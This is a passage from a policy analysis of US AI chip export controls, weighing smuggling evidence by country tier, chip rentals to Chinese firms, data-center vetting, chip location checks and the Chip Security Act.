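| Janford Realtor | United States; Malaysia and Thailand (Tier 2) | 400 | Charged in 2025 |

All the transit countries named in the table were in Tier 2. Tier 1 countries appear much less often, though one of Anthropic's examples of smuggling involved a company in South Korea, which was in Tier 1. Four of the seven cases started in the United States, which BIS did not rank. A front company in Texas can buy chips from an American supplier without exporting anything, and BIS can intervene only when the chips leave the country.

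### How much leaked, and by what route

Researchers have also tried to estimate undetected smuggling. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, these chips would make up about a tenth of the computing power China acquired for training that year.

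Epoch AI made two estimates of its own, one of chips leaving the legal supply chain and one of chips reaching users in China. They should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to do both. For the first, it discounted the alleged cases for exaggeration and scaled them up for undetected ones, which gave a median of 530,000 H100s. It guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by what each might sell in a year, added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer, and got 700,000.

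Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100s through the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This does not independently confirm the CNAS figure, because Epoch AI took its method for counting dealers and several of the numbers in it from CNAS.

These estimates are good evidence that chips leaked in large numbers, which supports having some control outside China. But they are little help in judging the ranking because they do not break the chips down by transit country. The number of dealers could be the same whether their chips passed through Malaysia or the Netherlands.

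A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, points to possible smuggling through Malaysia. It reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Chinese importers have little reason to hide such goods, since selling the restricted chips is legal in China. At $25,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal the price of nearly 130,000 H100s. But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. One customs service may record where goods were made and the other where they were sent next, so Epoch AI says only that the gap is "consistent with" smuggling.

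### More chips, more cases

A country that imports many chips will have more smuggling cases even if its buyers are as honest as anyone else's. CSIS counted more Tier 1 than Tier 2 countries planning very large data centers, so if diversion depended only on the number of chips imported, Tier 1 should have had a good share of the cases. Its near absence from them is the best evidence that BIS's tiers reflected a real difference in risk. Distance from China does not explain it, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all Tier 1 countries, are closer to China than Singapore, a Tier 2 country.

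Singapore looks worse after this adjustment. One of its ministers said in February 2025 that products physically delivered there brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia earned about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, so Singapore's share was under $1.3 billion. Epoch AI values the hardware in the Aperia and Li Ming cases at $390 million over about 16 months. On these figures, at least a fifth of the supply to Singapore went to people now accused of fraud. The true share may be much lower, because the defendants allegedly bought from server makers, and Nvidia may have counted those chips as deliveries to the country where the servers were assembled.

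The adjustment has the opposite effect for Malaysia. Developers were building one of the world's largest groups of data centers there, so even a large number of diverted chips could be a small fraction of imports.

The number of court cases also depends on what each country's authorities investigate and can prosecute. Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, and its prosecutors could act because lying to a supplier is fraud under Singapore law, even if the lie was meant to evade another country's export controls. Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips only since July 2025, and it still requires none to import them. Before then, a company could probably have sent chips on from Malaysia without breaking Malaysian export law, which left prosecutors little to charge. Ranking the two countries by court cases would put Singapore below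 Malaysia partly because Singapore had done more about diversion. BIS had named preventive measures as a criterion for trust, yet it put both countries in the same tier.

Malaysia is increasing its scrutiny of AI chip shipments. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and enforcement agencies will help with the review. The review may well find more cases, which would be evidence of better policing as much as of higher risk.

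Tier 1 countries may have fewer known cases of diversion partly because fewer people have searched for them there. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that studies illicit networks, identified three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes. It combined Chinese government records and company data with trade data from Southeast Asia, so it was better placed to find a route through Malaysia than one through Germany.

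### Chips that never moved

Epoch AI's estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rented in foreign data centers. Until November 2026, US law generally allowed such rentals if the customer was not under sanctions and did not plan a prohibited use.

Renting chips could matter more than smuggling them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents were sold from 2022 through 2025, and that about 9 million of them were commercially available to rent. That is nearly 14 times the median estimate for smuggled chips, but all customers could rent from this supply, so Chinese companies can have rented only part of it.

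Ranking physical destinations cannot by itself prevent companies from renting chips remotely, because the chips stay where the seller sent them. A data center in Osaka could rent every chip to a company in Shenzhen without diverting any.

The certificate that chip owners in Tier 1 had to sign would have caught some rentals for frontier training, but only if the model was closed and took at least 10^26 operations to train. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion of its weights active for each token. By the formula BIS used, that is:

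6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's training run used about a thirtieth of the threshold amount of computing power, and DeepSeek also published the model's weights. A Japanese cloud company could have rented DeepSeek the chips for that run without breaking its promise.

The headquarters test would have caught Chinese companies that bought chips for their own data centers abroad. One of the seven firms that BIS blacklisted in November, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Apex's suppliers had needed a license to sell it advanced chips since 2023, regardless of how BIS viewed Singapore. But the test did not apply when Alibaba was a customer of another company's data center.

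The test could also miss a company that was under Chinese influence but had no Chinese parent. Singapore's government described Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, as one of Megaspeed's key controllers. But a supplier that saw only a Singapore address and no foreign parent would have had no reason under the test to apply for a license.

BIS closed much of this gap in November 2026 with its worldwide control on rentals to Chinese companies. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the end of loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Using a loophole is normally lawful, but BIS also made what Morrison Foerster calls contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies.

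### Five names out of 130

All five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) had been in Tier 2. That looks like a success for the ranking, but Tier 2 was so large that chance could easily have produced it. Apart from countries that already needed licenses, BIS had 148 to choose from: 18 in Tier 1 and 130 in Tier 2. The probability of drawing five names at random and getting only Tier 2 countries is:

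130/148 × 129/147 × 128/146 × 127/145 × 126/144 ≈ 0.52

Officials do not draw names at random, and most of the 130 countries have hardly any advanced chips to divert. Most countries with large data centers are Tier 1 partners, so the absence of any Tier 1 name means more than this figure indicates.

But the November list only weakly confirms the 2025 ranking, because the same agency wrote both and had diplomatic reasons to spare close allies each time. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country account of its evidence. The cases in the table support naming Malaysia and Singapore and, to a lesser extent, Thailand. The only hint of Indonesia is the blacklisted firm PT Megaspeed International, which BIS listed under Malaysia but whose name begins with the Indonesian company prefix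 "PT". Brazil does not appear in any of the cases.

The ranking was worse at narrowing down which countries posed a risk. BIS had planned quotas for 130 countries that had never needed a license, and by the end of 2026 it wanted licenses for only five of them. The other 125 may be safe, or they may have too few chips to attract attention. Nothing in the public cases suggests that more chips were diverted from Poland or Switzerland than from Italy or Spain.

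Defenders of the rule can reply that smugglers move, as Carnegie warned, so a country without cases today may have some next year. That is a good reason to watch more than five countries, but it applies to Tier 1 as well as Tier 2. A front company driven out of Malaysia could move to South Korea, in Tier 1, or Poland, in Tier 2. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, South Korea would have been the better choice because its buyers had no quota. The low number of Tier 1 cases comes from years when smugglers had no need to go there, so it does not show how those countries would have coped with smuggling once Tier 2 became harder to use.

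The quotas might have stopped some of the alleged schemes. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were nearly three times Malaysia's allocation through 2027, even counting each as only an H100. Some arrived before 2025 and would not have counted, but a buyer of that size would soon have had to undergo vetting. The chips in the ALX and Janford cases would have fit under the small-order limit of 1,700 H100s a year. A worldwide quota for unvetted buyers would have restricted Megaspeed just as much without ranking countries.

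### Data that would settle it

The most basic missing figure is the number of advanced chips each country received. Chip and server makers hold much of this data, and BIS would have collected more through reports under the AI Diffusion Rule. With those totals, researchers could compare the fraction of chips that went missing in each tier instead of the number of cases.

BIS would also need to look for missing chips where it did not suspect diversion. Inspectors normally visit buyers they have a reason to suspect, so their results cannot be used to estimate how common diversion is. If they picked 300 chips at random from all those sold in Tier 1 and found every one in place, they could be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent had gone missing there (statisticians estimate this limit by dividing three by the sample size). Repeating the check in Tier 2 would show whether the difference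 between the tiers was large enough to justify quotas. Sampling chips instead of companies matters because a single large buyer can account for most of the loss.

An easier test would use trade records. Researchers could repeat the Malaysian comparison for South Korea, the Netherlands and every other country with a sizable server trade, using the same years and categories of goods. Any such test should give the most weight to cases that began after January 2025, because officials may have drawn up the tiers with earlier smuggling in mind. A match with cases they already knew about would not show that the ranking could predict new ones.

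## Whether checks on data centers can replace trust in countries

A country's smuggling record would matter less if American officials could look inside each data center. Validated end user (VEU) status relied on this idea. It let a company in a less trusted country obtain large numbers of chips by accepting security conditions and inspections. In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it could account for the risk of diversion or misuse posed by a buyer's location "with appropriate mitigation measures". Officials would consider the destination, the amount of computing power and the security the buyer had agreed to. It is less clear why BIS also had to rank countries if good security can make up for a risky location.

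### What an inspector could confirm

BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* set conditions for vetted data centers in five main areas. An outsider can confirm some of these conditions much more easily than others.

| What to check | Who could check it | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | BIS and other agencies, from company filings and intelligence | Hidden owners and informal influence |
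| Buildings and networks | Accredited outside assessors, once a year | Staff conduct between assessments |
| Number of chips | BIS inspectors, by serial number | Chips that leave between visits |
| Customers | The data center company | Whether a customer is a front for someone else |
| Uses | The data center company, from its logs | What a customer is computing |

The VEU review examined ownership more closely than the headquarters test did. Applicants had to report stakes held by, and debts owed to, firms from Macau or arms-embargoed countries. BIS exempted only holdings below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, and only if the applicant's shares traded mainly on an exchange in a Tier 1 country. BIS would also check owners and senior managers for ties to China. That might have caught a case like Megaspeed, which the headquarters test could miss.

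Chips are the easiest thing to check. Vetted companies had to submit counts twice a year, which also covered chips they had lost, broken, moved or resold. Inspectors could verify a count by checking a random sample of serial numbers. If a company reported 40,000 H100s and inspectors found all 300 chips in their sample, probably fewer than about 400 would be missing. Finding every chip in a sample of 1,200 would lower that limit to about 100. Inspectors would have to visit at short notice, though, or the company could bring missing chips back in time.

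The hardest thing to check is how chips are used. A data center company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may not know what the customer does with them. A training run the size of DeepSeek V3's would occupy 2,000 H100s for about 19 days at their theoretical peak speed, and longer in practice. It could look the same on an invoice as a drug company's simulations. The data center company could learn more by reading the customer's code, but few customers would accept that. BIS also made vetted companies responsible for keeping their chips from supporting censorship or unlawful surveillance, which an inspector can hardly confirm by visiting a server room.

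### What happened to the VEU program

BIS opened the program to data centers in October 2024. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, BIS promised "quick and reliable" exports to approved companies. Suppliers can use the program only for companies on BIS's public list. On 4 February 2025, the list had eight names, seven in China and one in India, and none was a data center. They were mostly chipmakers and suppliers of chipmaking equipment, which BIS had approved under an older version of the program.

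Four months is a short time for a review of this kind, so the empty record does not prove that the program had failed. But the large approvals that followed took other forms. Humain and G42 got their chips through specific approvals from the Commerce Department, and BIS created a separate list of approved firms for the UAE. US export law keeps applications confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many data centers applied, if any, or how long officials spent reviewing the applications.

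The government had prepared for exports to universal and national VEUs. A notice to shippers, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, introduced a separate customs code for each. The security conditions were still in the regulations in late August 2026, more than a year after BIS said it would not enforce the rule that created them.

The approval process was one obstacle. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments to approve a company unanimously, but lets it remove one by majority vote. One department's objection could therefore keep a company out, however good its guards and logs were. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS acknowledged the data center program had more barriers to entry than the older program. A failed application did little legal harm, since BIS would still consider the company for ordinary licenses, but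 the company would already have paid for its security.

Vetted status is also not permanent. In September 2025, BIS (2025) withdrew it from three chipmakers in China, including plants owned by Samsung and SK hynix, both from South Korea, a Tier 1 country. A data center company in India deciding whether to rebuild its server halls to American standards had reason to wonder how long its own approval would last.

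### How much BIS can inspect

For fiscal 2024, Congress gave BIS about $191 million for its work on every kind of controlled export, from machine tools to computer chips. The Nvidia hardware in the Super Micro indictment was worth 13 times as much. In the early 2020s, BIS completed more than a thousand end-use checks a year, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. For these checks, BIS relies partly on a few export control officers at American embassies and consulates. In 2023, one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

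These figures suggest that BIS could inspect a limited number of large sites but could not follow up with every company that bought a hundred chips under the small-order exception. Visiting 100 vetted data centers twice a year would take 200 checks. That is possible, but it would use a large share of the bureau's capacity, especially since counting chips in a data center takes longer than finding one machine in a factory.

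Approving companies by name may not save BIS much work either. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that its new treatment of the UAE, which covers military and space equipment as well as chips, would reduce license applications by only about 50 a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also leave more of the checking to companies. Its November 2026 rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to examine their customers, including whether people in Macau or embargoed countries directly or indirectly control them. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest, which would also make auditing easier. Leaving the checks to companies costs the government little, but data centers earn money from the customers they are supposed to investigate, so they may not investigate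 them thoroughly.

### Chips that report their location

Inspectors would have less to do if chips could prove where they were. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and this one has to go both ways, so:

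maximum distance in kilometers ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be no more than about 500 kilometers away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. A smuggler would have to copy a distant chip's key to make it seem near, because delaying the answer only makes a chip seem farther away.

Location checks are less useful near a border. Warsaw is less than 200 kilometers from Brest, a city in Belarus, which is under a US arms embargo. A server in Warsaw would need an answer from a chip within about 2 milliseconds to rule out Brest, and ordinary network delays can be longer than that. More servers near the border would help. Even then, the checks would not show who was using the chip, so they would not catch rentals to Chinese companies.

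Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some kind of location check on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can, as far as practicable, reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The requirement would apply to covered chips sent to any foreign country, so chips in Munich and Kuala Lumpur would both need a mechanism. The bill therefore offers an alternative to ranking countries, although it still depends on a list of forbidden destinations.

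The law's effect would depend on which mechanism Commerce chose, such as location signals, inspections or statements from the companies themselves. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the bill describes on-site audits as "periodic" and does not require them to be random. Owners who know when auditors are coming can move things beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits. The objection is sound, and it applies even more to company statements, which would add little to the promises that chip buyers already make.

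The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes Representative Bill Foster's account of the company's reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster cosponsored the bill, and Nvidia neither put this in writing nor confirmed his account. Both positions could be right, since Nvidia may be able to build a tracking system that smaller chip designers can't. Nobody yet knows how well such a system would resist a determined smuggler.

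Foreign buyers may object as well. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in a chip made for the Chinese market. A Polish or Indian ministry might also hesitate to buy chips that send data to an American company, even if they send only their location.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but it had a good chance of passing. It was one of three chip security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, supported adding a group of chip bills on 3 December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) puts the number of bills at three and reports that Scott's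 approval was the last they needed.

### The test that Australia and Britain had to pass

Inspections and location signals check companies and chips, but the United States has also checked governments' export controls against a published standard. It did so under AUKUS, its defense technology partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom. In the defense act for fiscal 2024, Congress offered the two countries an exemption from most licensing of American military goods. The executive branch first had to certify that their export controls were comparable to American ones and that both countries gave the United States a similar exemption. The law explained much of what "comparable" meant, including control over where American items went next, limits on technology sent electronically, cooperation with American agencies, and penalties for violations.

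The test led Australia to create new criminal offenses for passing controlled military technology to foreigners, even inside Australia. The State Department was not ready to certify either country in April 2024 and certified both only in August. Even then, the exemption covered only individually approved companies and left out the most sensitive technologies.

Without waiting for the certification, BIS removed many of its own license requirements for both countries on 19 April 2024, according to a notice quoted by Visual Compliance (2024). Therefore, only the State Department's part of the AUKUS arrangement depended on the stated test.

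For chips, Poland would already meet most of a similar test on paper, since it applies the EU's common export regulation and belongs to all four export-control regimes. But chips move freely from Poland to other EU countries, so Poland would have to keep records of large shipments, or the United States would have to assess the EU as a whole. American officials would probably also want to see inspections and prosecutions on Poland's borders with Belarus and Russia.

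Singapore would have to change its laws more. It has its own law on strategic goods, but its government has said it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A comparable system would make it a crime in Singapore to send a restricted chip to China, whereas prosecutors in the Aperia case had to rely on allegations of lying to suppliers. The decision would be as much political as technical, since China is one of Singapore's largest trading partners.

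A list based on a stated test can still be unfair. Congress wrote this test for two close allies it had already chosen, and Poland could not have applied. But Australia at least knew which laws to change, while Lithuania's economy minister had no such guidance in January 2025.

### Whether inspection needs a trusted host

American inspectors can enter a building in another country only if the host government allows it. The host's own officers often take part, as Singapore's did when American officials inspected Megaspeed. In the UAE, BIS works with local authorities to watch for front companies. The VEU conditions also depended on the host, since even a universal VEU could lose its right to operate in a country whose government ended its arrangement with the United States. And private guards can't stop an army from seizing the chips. On this view, checks add to trust but don't replace it,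 and a well-run data center in an unreliable country is still a risk.

This is a strong argument for requiring cooperation but a weak one for ranking countries as BIS did. Officials can see whether a government admits inspectors, and they can pressure one that does not. *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that in October 2022 the United States warned that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevented end-use checks. The following August, BIS removed 27 Chinese parties from its list of buyers it could not verify, because it had completed checks on them. If pressure can get inspectors into China, the United States hardly needs to place Poland or Portugal in Tier 1 to carry out inspections there.

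The argument is also an objection to how the rule treated Tier 1. If trust works only together with checks, BIS should have vetted large data centers in Germany and Japan too. It accepted trust as a substitute for checks in Tier 1 but required both in Tier 2.

The opposing view is that checks make country ranks unnecessary. BIS could vet every large data center outside the United States by the same standard, so that a Polish company and a German one with the same owners, guards and customers would get the same answer. BIS would also learn more about chips rented to Chinese companies from Tier 1 data centers. The main drawbacks are that Tier 1 companies would lose an easy exemption and BIS would have many more sites to inspect.

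However, BIS can vet only companies that apply, and a front company that wants a hundred chips will not apply. BIS would still need a rule for unvetted buyers, either one small limit for all of them or a judgment about their countries. Chip location checks might eventually make a single limit workable, because they would cover small buyers as well as large ones.

Checks are also less useful for model weights than for chips. An inspector who finds 400 chips missing can stop the next shipment, but nobody can undo the copying of a model's weights. This is the best reason for the AI Diffusion Rule's stricter treatment of weights. However, it does not show that a Polish owner would be more likely than a German one to let weights be copied, and BIS gave no evidence for that.
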